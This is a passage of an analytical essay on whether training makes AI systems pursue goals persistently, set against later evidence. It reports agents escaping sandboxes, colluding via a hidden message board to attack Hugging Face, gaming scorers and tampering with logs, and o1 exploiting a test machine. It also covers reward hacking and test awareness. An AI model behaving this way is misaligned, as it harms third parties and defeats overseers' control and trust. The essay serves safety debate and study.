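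Christiano also found the foreshadowing example weak, because a writer, human or machine, can decide what will happen, note it down and plant hints while writing. Another commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If so, he was 85% confident that an AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" meant, and that nobody knew how to measure it. The forecaster suggested polling alignment researchers on how much a given system seemed to want things, and asked what Soares was looking at when he judged that GPT wanted little. That was a fair question, because Soares had defined wanting in terms of behaviour and should have been able to say which behaviour would settle a bet.

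One of Soares's defenders quoted his answer to a similar request, in which he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's later proposal, roughly that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But Soares called this only a tangential test of the relevant ability. It measures original thought, and a model could fail it while being extremely persistent, so it did not give Christiano the example he had asked for.

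### Whether people can do the returning

Another commenter accepted the argument for planning, where a system has to respond to events as they happen, but doubted it for design. An AI might design a rocket in one pass, much as a language model answers a question. Human engineers would build a prototype, see what their specification had left out, and ask for a better design, so they would be the ones who kept returning to the target. The commenter still saw a smaller danger, that some of the designs the engineers accept may mislead them into thinking they got what they wanted.

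The commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that design is itself a long task. An engineer tries an idea, sees how it fails and tries another, which has the same structure as getting past obstacles in the world, even if it all happens in her head. The commenter found that reply less convincing as language models got better at reasoning, because a large enough network might do in one pass what people can only do by reflection.

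Soares had answered the general version of this objection in an earlier comment, which somebody quoted in the thread. He argued that reality is too chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. Chess already shows the problem. If the opponent has 30 possible moves at each of 40 turns, a complete plan needs a reply for each of

30⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁹

sequences of moves, whereas a program that plays as the game goes along only has to deal with the one sequence that happens. A biologist would have the same difficulty if she tried to write down in advance how she would rethink her theory after every possible experimental result. Soares concluded that an AI that only answers questions could not hand over a finished plan for a hard problem. It would either recommend running some reasoner in real time, or ask to see each new observation and advise on the next action. He thought people would then have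 to align whatever was doing that continuing work.

A commenter asked why people could not just ask the model again each time something changed. The model would have to be good at saying which action is best now, but it would not have to care how the project ends. If a person reviewed each hour of an AI's work on a six-month project and rated how well it seemed to serve the goal, an AI that learned from those ratings might come to want its reviewer's approval, but it would have much less reason to want the project to succeed. The commenter granted that this could be less efficient than training on the final result. Soares could have replied that the reviewer's approval is also a target, but an AI that wants a good rating for the next hour is less frightening than the one he described, and the example shows that a long project does not by itself require a system with long-term aims.

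### A scaffold and its prompt

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an early agent scaffold, meaning software that runs a language model in a loop with tools, memory and a stated task. The user types in a goal, and AutoGPT sends it to the model with a list of available commands, such as searching the web or writing a file. The model replies with a plan and a command. AutoGPT carries out the command, adds the result to the text and asks the model what to do next. AutoGPT attracted a lot of attention, though it often got stuck repeating itself. The loop supplied some of the constancy that the model lacked by including the goal in the text at every step.

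By Soares's definition, a model in such a loop has weak wants, because it suggests a way past an obstacle and then another if that fails. Christiano thought this made the definition useless for the debate. People who said language models wanted little already knew that a model could follow a goal in its prompt. They meant that models did not seem to have preferences about their own training, or preferences that stayed the same across situations. If a system pursues X when asked for X and Y when asked for Y, whoever writes the prompt controls what it wants. Arguments for catastrophe rely on people being unable to control an AI's aims or test for them. Christiano said that moving from wanting in the sense of following a prompt to wanting in the sense of having such preferences was "a sleight of hand".

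Another commenter, who disagreed with Soares but tried to state the case for his side, suggested considering the model and its scaffold as one system. Together they steer towards an outcome, even though someone who studies the model alone may find nothing that looks like wanting. Developers have reason to give the combined system more freedom as problems get harder, because it works faster when it does not have to wait for people. It could therefore become dangerous even if nobody trained a network with goals of its own. The commenter personally expected developers to have good ways to avoid this.

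Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that scaffolded agents might achieve long-term aims without the kind of wanting that should frighten people, though he did not claim that they were bound to be safe. He compared the model to a short-sighted employee who does each day's work while a manager plans for the long term. Engineers write the scaffold and understand why it works, and they can read the agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Greenblatt said that agents would lose this advantage if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that.

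Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, defended much of what Soares had written. He described wanting as a spectrum, and said that prompting and scaffolds like AutoGPT had already moved language models along it. He agreed that an AI whose wants people could read and set through its prompt would be "super safe", but said it would still count as wanting things. He proposed that people first establish that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and then argue about whether the wants of future systems will be transparent and controllable. He put much of his own hope in keeping an AI's reasoning readable, and believed Soares agreed that people would be in fairly good shape if developers managed this up to human level and beyond.

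Greenblatt thought Kokotajlo was probably misreading Soares, who had called success at long tasks without wanting "a contradiction" or at least an extreme surprise. If wanting includes following a prompt, Greenblatt said, it would be more useful to show people examples of language-model agents achieving goals and explain why that could become dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that he was already making almost exactly that pitch.

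Kokotajlo's order of questions is reasonable, but following it makes the post a weaker answer to the people Soares was addressing. Most of them wanted to know whether language models' lack of stubborn, unrequested aims should count against the old picture of AI risk. On the milder reading, Soares explained why companies would build agents but left open whether those agents would have such aims. Only his claim about unintended targets addresses that question, and it was the claim he had argued for least.

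A LessWrong reviewer later gave the clearest statement of what the post got right. In the reviewer's account, someone worried about AI is relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals, but an investor is disappointed and pays somebody to fix it. The reviewer still voted against including the post among the best of 2023, mainly because it omitted three reasons for hope: an AI might also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough to overrule its other aims; its wants might not carry over to situations where it could turn on people; and people could decide not to build such systems.

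### From minutes to hours

Investors did pay, and the best-known record of the result comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI systems are. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks many times. It fits a curve to the results and finds the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model completes it in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

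METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, lists time horizons of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours.

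GPT-4 came out about three years before METR tested Mythos Preview, and the horizon grew more than 270-fold in that time. If each minute of a skilled person's work carries the same chance of a setback that the model cannot get past, as in the 50-step case, a horizon of three and a half minutes implies a chance of about 18% per minute. A horizon of 16 hours implies about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. Real tasks are less uniform. A longer horizon also doesn't show whether a model makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them, and Soares's argument is mostly about recovery.

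*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), a study presented at the NeurIPS conference, comes closer to testing Soares's premise. It starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. The experimenters built simple tests for these abilities and compared models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Soares would expect this, but the results were preliminary, and stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so many unrelated tests would also correlate closely with SWE-bench.

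Longer time horizons alone do not show which side of the 2023 argument was right. METR gives the models it tests a stated task and scores the result, so a model can do very well while pursuing only the task it was given. Christiano could therefore accept all of METR's results without giving up his position. Which side is right depends on what agents do when finishing a task conflicts with what people allow.

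### The Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of the institute's test runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol noticed the constraint it was breaking and went ahead anyway. The tests do not measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use, where tasks are usually possible and developers leave their safeguards on.

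A more serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only several days later that its own agents were responsible.

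Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021 and now worked at METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behaviour with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and with Greenblatt, who had compared scaffolded models to short-sighted employees. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the test's scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

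Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) said in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had begun with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent that had started several others. In fact, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face.

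The assumption in early accounts was that the agents were looking for the answers. Alexander wrote in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answer key on its servers. However, the investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. That aim is narrow and does not suggest a plan to harm people or take control of anything beyond the test.

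By Soares's definition, the agents wanted to pass the scorer. They ran into isolated sandboxes, a lack of internet access and a scorer that rejected their cheats, and they kept returning to the same target. But much of this persistence came from the group. Hugging Face had described a swarm of "short-lived sandboxes", and the messages let some agents continue what others had begun. This resembles the 2023 suggestion that a combined system can steer towards an outcome even if its parts would not do so on their own.

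The incident went beyond anything the commenters had discussed in one respect. In Greenblatt's employee analogy, engineers acted as the manager by building the scaffold and choosing its goal, but OpenAI's agents built part of their own scaffold. According to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), the agents had been using a store of software packages as a message board since May, and they treated the messages there as an authority, apparently on a par with instructions from developers. They wrote in English or something close to it. Kokotajlo had hoped that readable reasoning would let people see trouble coming, but OpenAI failed for two months to notice what was going on, so the messages mainly helped the investigators who came afterwards.

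Alexander used the incident against people who say that language models have no goals and only imitate. He granted that the agents were in some sense following OpenAI's instruction to pass a test. But he thought misalignment was always going to look like that, since an AI that turns the world into paperclips has also done what somebody asked. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an agent to want only what the author of its prompt had in mind, because the agents tampered with logs, which OpenAI had presumably not asked them to do.

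The incident does not clearly favour Soares over Christiano. Soares had predicted that an agent would pursue correlates of the intended goal, and getting a scorer to accept a cheat is a correlate of solving the problem. Christiano had predicted that a system would come to want reward or something correlated with it, and a passing score fits that prediction at least as well. Both could have expected this result, though Christiano's prediction is more specific about which correlate to look for.

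Mowshowitz wrote more emphatically in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the incident matched people's predictions on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He added that if somebody had posted it on LessWrong as fiction, readers would have dismissed it as too obvious. He was right that the agents treated people's restrictions as obstacles, as Soares had warned. But the prediction that matters most to MIRI concerns an AI whose aims reach far beyond its task, and these agents were apparently trying to pass the test throughout.

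OpenAI's test conditions were also unusual. Alexander noted that a cybersecurity test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for it, and that some experts thought the company had set up its test environment badly. Leech and Fraser add that the agents could not solve some ExploitGym problems legitimately, so they had to cheat or fail on those. Training probably contributed too. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, reports that in May OpenAI was training a model to keep trying even when a task felt impossible, and sometimes mistakenly gave it tasks that were impossible.

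Most of OpenAI's agents took no part. Leech and Fraser report that the company ran "tens of thousands" of them in the July period and that 1,196 found the message board. If there were 20,000, that is about 6%. But agents that never found the board could not have joined in, so this low share is weak evidence of how obedient they were. Of the agents that found it, more than 700, or nearly six in ten, used it to discuss cheating. At least one agent refused to participate after concluding that another agent had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face.

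The investigation had limits. One LessWrong reader complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for allowing an independent inquiry. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so it excluded a later episode that Patel thought was even more concerning, in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

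A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when agents can share what they learn. Suppose one agent in 100 would look for a way out of its sandbox, and half of the others would use a way out if shown one. If 1,000 agents work separately, about ten will try to escape. If they share a message board and one of the ten succeeds, about 500 could follow. A tester who ran each agent alone would have measured a rate of 1%.

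## Reinforcement learning: training on outcomes

When Soares and Christiano argued about wanting in 2023, language models had learned mostly from human text and human ratings. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI (2024) said it trained the o1 series to do this with "large-scale reinforcement learning". Several pessimists thought their old argument now began to apply to language models, because a leading company was rewarding its models for getting results.

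### How outcome-based training works

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or software that must pass certain tests. The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer, and the program marks the result right or wrong. Gradient descent then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in successful attempts and less likely to reason as it did in failed ones. The developers repeat this over many tasks.

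The checker scores only the outcome, so training makes every step in a successful attempt more likely, including pointless detours and lucky guesses. Good ideas appear in successful attempts more often, so over thousands of attempts they are reinforced the most. A model can learn in this way to detect when an approach is failing, or to try one strategy after another, without anyone showing it how.

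Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts people's writing, and RLHF scores it using people's ratings. When a program checks the result instead, the model gets full marks if the result passes, even if it used a method that no person would approve of.

A simplified version of the process shows how cheating can spread. Suppose developers collect a model's successful attempts at programming tasks, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. Honest work passes the tests 30% of the time. Tampering with the tests gets a pass 90% of the time, and the model tampers in 1% of its attempts. The share of tampering among the successes is

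(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9%.

The odds of tampering triple with every round, and after five rounds the model tampers in about 71% of its attempts, although nobody asked it to. A checker that catches some of the tampering slows this down, but honest work has the advantage only if the checker catches more than two thirds of it. A model can succeed at a task with no honest solution only by cheating, and Patel reported that OpenAI sometimes gave a model impossible tasks by mistake.

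The same arithmetic is also somewhat reassuring, because training can't strengthen tampering if the model never tampers to begin with. What a model learned from human text therefore affects which habits outcome-based training can strengthen.

In 2021, Yudkowsky described a hard problem to Ngo in terms of actions, their results, and a score for the results. Outcome-based training fits that description closely, while pretraining fits it badly because a model's predictions don't affect anything. Outcome-based training also makes the comparison with human evolution fairer, because evolution selected for results too. But a coding exercise may take minutes rather than a lifetime, and a model can do well at it without having goals that extend beyond it.

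### From the 2023 arguments to o1

In 2023, Yudkowsky was more concerned with what a large enough predictor might become. Others connected the danger more directly to reinforcement learning. In the discussion of Soares's post that November, Greenblatt was wary of agents whose power came mostly from reinforcement learning, and Christiano expected successful systems to end up wanting reward.

Demski, who had worked at MIRI, responded to the new models late in 2024 with *o1 is a bad idea* (Demski 2024). He began by pointing out that GPT-4 does not suggest turning the solar system into paperclips when asked for a plan to make them, or count the death of all living things as a success when asked to eliminate cancer. MIRI had tried to make human concepts formal enough to support guarantees, which had proved very difficult. Language models had instead "basically" imported the informal concepts into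 a computer.

Demski thought these copies were good enough for much useful work but would fail under heavy optimisation, because a system that searches hard for whatever scores best will find the places where the copy differs from what people mean. In his view, o1's training moved AI back towards the situation the early writers had feared, where developers must specify human values exactly to avoid catastrophe.

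He also worried that people would lose a way of checking on the model. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, the steps help mainly because of what they mean in English, since nobody trained it to write prompts for itself. But training for o1 rewards any text that leads to better answers. In principle, the model could learn to use phrases as a private code that looks to a reader like ordinary reasoning or nonsense.

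One reader was surprised by the remark about paperclips and cancer. The reader had understood MIRI to say that it never expected AI to misread instructions so naively, and that GPT-4's good sense was therefore no reason to update. Another commenter answered that "misinterpretation" can mean either failing to understand an instruction or understanding it and acting on something else, and that it had not been clear in the past that AI would both understand instructions and follow them. Demski treated GPT-4's behaviour as a valuable property that o1 put at risk, whereas Yudkowsky, in arguing against Barnett, had seen little hope in it.

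Another commenter ranked four designs from safest to most dangerous:

1. a pretrained model with a little RLHF and a lot of scaffolding
2. a model trained to reason at length, with measures to keep its written reasoning faithful
3. the same model without those measures, so that it develops its own jargon
4. a model that reasons internally without writing words at all

The commenter expected capability to increase down the list, and predicted that companies would "gleefully" follow it while finding reasons to think everything was fine. Someone else doubted that the drift would go so far because, as far as they could tell, o1 relied on its pretrained sense of language to decide when to backtrack, and ambitious projects offer much less training data than maths problems.

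Demski's fear about language has only limited support so far. Nearly two years later, the agents in the Hugging Face incident still wrote to each other in something close to English, although such messages are not the same as a model's private reasoning.

### How the 2025 book explains wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the fullest version of the argument in the chapters "Learning to Want" and "You Don't Get What You Train For" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online summary, *Resources for Chapter 3*, says that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things, in the behaviourist sense Soares used in his 2023 post.

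They argue that developers demand better performance on harder problems, including some the AI has never encountered. Gradient descent then strengthens whichever mental habits helped, they say, and the AI gradually becomes "the sort of thing that plots and plans". They call this tenacity "a property of moves that win" and do not think it depends on having a particular kind of mind.

*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the online supplement, describes this as a gradual progression. A thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect the burrow. Each time she went in, he moved the cricket away, and she repeated the routine forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three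 repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a beaver mending its dam can probably go further, by noticing that a certain kind of twig breaks and choosing another.

Each step brings the animal closer to choosing actions by predicting their results, and they argue that even a little of this ability helps. A driver who knows the map can plan a new journey, which isn't possible with only a memorised list of turns for one route.

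The examples make it plausible that training for success on varied tasks favours flexible planning, but they are weaker evidence about which goals that planning will serve. The thermostat regulates the temperature of only one house, and a better map helps a driver reach a destination without determining what it is. The fourth chapter covers where goals come from.

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Soares described how developers reinforce long chains of reasoning that end in the right solution. He said there are many ways to succeed in training without doing exactly what anyone wanted. His example was human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well when such food was scarce, but the same taste later led their descendants to invent Oreos. Someone watching the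 ancestors would have seen people eating healthily, with perhaps a hint of trouble when they found a honeycomb.

Soares also distinguished two failures. A system may get exactly the score its designers specified, but in a way they would hate, as when a game-playing program drives in circles to collect points. Or it may pursue something other than the target. He considered the second failure more pressing for today's models, which seemed to him to have "shallow, superficial drives for proxies" of their training targets. His example was a chatbot that says, when asked, that a user showing signs of psychosis should get some sleep, but then encourages such a user's delusions.

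This example is good evidence that a model's behaviour can differ from its stated judgment. But Soares traced the flattery to training on users' approval, which is closer to RLHF, so the example adds little to the case that outcome-based training in particular produces strange goals. The book's thesis also requires more than a "shallow" drive, because a shallow drive towards flattery does not imply any plan for the future.

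### The o1 security test

The book's third chapter illustrates wanting with an episode from OpenAI's safety tests. In a passage quoted by the blogger cipher, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that o1 "went hard" and behaved "as if it wanted to succeed".

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024, gives the original account. OpenAI was running exercises in which a model hacks into a practice server to find hidden text. In one attempt, a bug prevented the server from starting. The model searched the network and found that the testers had accidentally left open a control interface for the machine running the exercise. It briefly tried to repair the server, and when that failed, it used the interface to start a modified copy that printed the hidden text.

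OpenAI's account supports the book's description of the behaviour. The model hit an obstacle, tried an ordinary fix, and then found another way to reach the target. OpenAI wrote that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. It also called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it had expected, and said the testing system as a whole remained secure.

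Some details make the episode less dramatic. The model was an early version of o1-preview without the final safety training, although the book, as cipher reports it, simply says o1. OpenAI used more than a hundred exercises and gave its models 12 attempts at each, or over 1,200 attempts per model. OpenAI said that better reasoning had made such behaviour more common, but it described only this case in detail and gave no rate. OpenAI's updated *o1 System Card* (December 2024) says the company did not observe the same behaviour in o1 on these tasks. o1 may have behaved better, or OpenAI may have improved its tests, since it had also changed its methods.

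Cipher thought the model might have been lucky, and that Yudkowsky and Soares were reading intent into a winning move after the fact. That is too dismissive, since the model made several connected choices that led to the hidden text. But cipher also asked what such an AI does if people leave it alone. A model like o1-preview does nothing, because it acts only when somebody gives it a task, and here OpenAI had told it to find the hidden text. The episode therefore illustrates the tenacity described in chapter 3 but not the unwanted goals described in chapter 4, and it belongs in the same category as Greenberg's racing game.

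Cipher later accepted the book's warning anyway, because companies are deliberately building AI to act with a purpose. In an argument under the LessWrong post *GPT-o1* about tests of o1, one side similarly said that people will give AIs forcefully worded goals and that this is dangerous enough. The other side replied that it may be bad if an AI deceives someone because its user told it to pursue a goal, but that this was no longer the claim that AI would deceive its developers for ends of its own.

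### Byrnes's thin layer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, shares the book's conclusion but thinks outcome-based training has changed language models less than many people suppose. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he described developers as "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top" of a model that had learned mainly by imitation. Shapira called this a "thin layer", and Byrnes agreed.

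His main reason is that a pass or a fail contains very little information. A model may write thousands of words in one attempt, and the checker returns a single bit. Training on the same amount of human text would correct the model at every token. So if a company used equal computing power for pretraining and outcome-based training, the outcome-based training would still change the network's parameters much less.

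Byrnes also cited a paper that found that models trained on outcomes seldom give an answer that the same model before that training would not have produced in 1,000 tries. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. By contrast, he estimated that pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, because a network with random parameters would essentially never write a correct solution. He acknowledged that he does not work at an AI company and that researchers outside the companies may not know the best current methods.

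Ten bits can account for very little of a model's knowledge, but it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, learning to recover from nine obstacles in ten raised the chance of finishing from about 8% to 78%. That tenfold improvement is little more than three bits. By the same measure, ten bits could turn something a pretrained model does once in 1,000 attempts into something it usually does. Byrnes may be right about where models get their abilities, but that does not settle how safe the layer is.

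He accepted that outcome-based training makes models somewhat ruthless, and said this was clearer in early models such as OpenAI's o3, before companies learned to limit the damage. He attributed current models' mostly pleasant behavior to the imitation learning that comes before this training. He concluded that Claude's niceness is no evidence either way about much more powerful AI.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes 2026) argues that the only two known ways for an AI to do impressive things are to imitate skilled people and to search for actions that produce a desired result. The search tends to turn mild aims into extreme ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because the training can penalise only the lies it detects.

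Byrnes illustrated the limits of imitation with a thought experiment. Somebody seals millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checks whether they have invented new sciences, as humanity did. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep and build on, and human text could not guide them because it would not cover the new sciences. He thinks the only workable method is to keep whatever leads to good results, and that over time this would dilute everything the models had learned from people.

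Byrnes expects language models to go on relying mainly on imitation and never become superintelligent, while some other kind of AI does. If developers instead find a way to push language models far beyond human knowledge, he expects the models to become ruthless by default. He does not claim that results-based learning always produces ruthlessness, since evolution gave people social instincts, but he says nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

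### Whether the human base will keep control

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. The commenter argued that Byrnes should therefore be less sure that models still get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and less willing to rely on papers from before the change.

The layer is also harder to measure when one model's output is used to train the next. In January 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted Gwern's suggestion that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 finds a correct solution, developers can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The next model would then be imitating text that a checker had selected for its results. Byrnes regards training on written examples as fairly safe because people create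 and vet them. If Gwern is right about how companies use these models, that protection weakens with each generation, and imitation becomes harder to distinguish from consequentialism.

The commenter who raised the growing share also thought an optimist could say that a model that starts from human imitation may acquire human-like goals even as it gets better at achieving results. The commenter imagined clever adults in the sealed box who could remember only the last hour but could write. By taking obsessive notes they might still invent a great deal, and their human social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitated them well enough might be as inventive without becoming ruthless. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but do not imitate the learning itself in a way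 that carries over to a new subject.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a related source of optimism. On this view, a model has learned many human-like characters, and "helpful" is a real feature of some of them, so developers can select a helpful character with a few dozen examples. The post presents Anthropic's safety plan as relying on something like this and calls the theory incomplete. The theory does fit the experience of Shapira, who has long expected disaster. He told Byrnes that agents such as Claude Code, which work for a while and then wait for the next instruction, had turned out easier to build than he had thought, and he called this a slight but real update.

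The cheating example suggests how both views could be partly right. Pretraining determines which behaviours a model tries, and outcome-based training determines which of them become more common. A strong grounding in human text would help most if it made tampering extremely rare from the start, and if developers watched the rate closely enough to stop training before tampering became many times more common. It would help much less if models had learned from that text that people often cheat.

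### Goals and shortcuts in the evidence

When a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, they usually call it reward hacking. One contributor to *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, would keep that term for training and call the same behaviour in later tests "specification gaming". The distinction is useful because a model gets no reward during a test, so if it cheats there, it is either applying a habit learned in training or reading its instructions very literally.

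A shortcut of this kind should appear only where there is a score to win and an easy way to win it. A lasting goal should lead to behaviour that serves the same end across situations, including ones without a score. o1-preview's results on the hardest hacking exercises look like shortcuts. OpenAI reported that the organisers had not foreseen most of the solutions. It said that in one case they had expected an advanced technique and the model used a simple one, which many human competitors would also have been pleased to find.

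**Awareness of tests.** In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found that o1-preview was better than OpenAI's older GPT-4o at scenarios that required a model to behave as its developers wished only while they were watching. Those tests measured whether a model could do this if the situation called for it. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

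This could easily be a learned shortcut. Every task in outcome-based training is a kind of test, so thinking about what the checker wants will often help a model pass, and the habit may carry over to safety tests. A model can also notice a test without having anything to hide. But the habit makes the evidence that people use to look for lasting goals less reliable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 4.0%, and the model will appear to have improved.

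**Cheating in 2026.** Reward hacking has persisted in models released since 2024. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI calls it "a common problem in training and evaluations" and discusses agents that use "unintended tools to gain an edge". In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often noticed the constraint it was breaking, which suggests that ignorance of the rules is not the main cause.

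The Hugging Face agents went furthest outside their permitted scope, and their attack is harder to call a shortcut because it took days to coordinate. But they were still pursuing a score. Evidence of a goal that lasted beyond the test would have to come from a setting where the score did not matter.

OpenAI's report also says that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". Persistence is a way of working that a model can carry from one task to the next, rather than a goal or a shortcut. Attention to whatever the scorer will accept may be another. A model with both habits would pursue a different goal each time its prompt changed, as Christiano said of language models in 2023. It could still do serious damage on any task where breaking its restrictions was the easiest way to get a passing score.

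## How allied writers updated differently

Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that language models had changed the route to superintelligence but not the outcome. Several writers who took the same arguments seriously drew other lessons. Steven Byrnes decided that people should worry about a different kind of AI, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth kept a research plan that hardly depends on language models. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo thought more about the years before superintelligence. The podcaster Liron Shapira became slightly less pessimistic because a capable AI agent had behaved well.

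### Byrnes and the machine after language models

Byrnes set out his position in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes 2023), posted in April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects language models to stop improving before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. Byrnes held this view for theoretical reasons, while some others held it because current models did not impress them or because they expected data or computing power to run out. He thought a dangerous AI would need reinforcement learning at its core, as the brain has, and he did not count RLHF because it only adjusts a model at the end of training. He kept most of his other reasons private in case they were right and helped somebody build such an AI sooner. Yudkowsky had done the same in 2021, and in both cases readers had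 little to test.

Byrnes was annoyed by people who thought a plateau would make AI safe. He gave the example of Sarah Constantin, a blogger who had explained why she was "not an AI doomer" while agreeing that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone by default. She doubted only that it would come soon and through bigger language models. Byrnes said he would be slightly less worried if he believed language models could become transformative. He thought people would eventually invent something better, which would be harder to align.

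He was fairly confident that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024, but he was much less sure about later years. He thought ten or twenty years was more than enough time for researchers to invent and scale up a new method. He also doubted that a pause on very large training runs would help. He estimated that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good AI chip, so a company with the right algorithm might need no more computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. If a pause pushed researchers from scaling to inventing algorithms, it could make a dangerous system arrive sooner. He asked researchers to stop publishing ideas that might lead to such a system, though he did not expect this to delay it much.

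In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau", which he blamed on sloppy thinking. He now said that language models might keep getting better at some things but would always be bad at others, and that this would keep them from becoming transformative. He compared them to chess programs, which have not plateaued either, since each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but are not going to take over the world.

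This is a retreat from the natural meaning of the original claim. METR's rising time horizons would count against a plateau, but they do not contradict the new version unless the tasks require one of the missing abilities. Byrnes had never claimed a forecasting record, and told a commenter in 2023 that his was "basically nonexistent". In the early 2026 interview, he told Liron Shapira that he had never had a strong view on how far language models would get, but that their success would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess.

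The new version is testable only if Byrnes can say which abilities are missing, and he tried to do so in the interview. A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during a task exists only in its context window, the text it can process at once. Byrnes thought a model might well invent a new mathematical concept by combining things it already knew. But he doubted that it could then spend months exploring the concept and building on it, because all the new knowledge would have to fit in the context window. He said people build up knowledge this way all the time, and not only in science. For example, someone who packs groceries every day gradually gets a feel for where things go.

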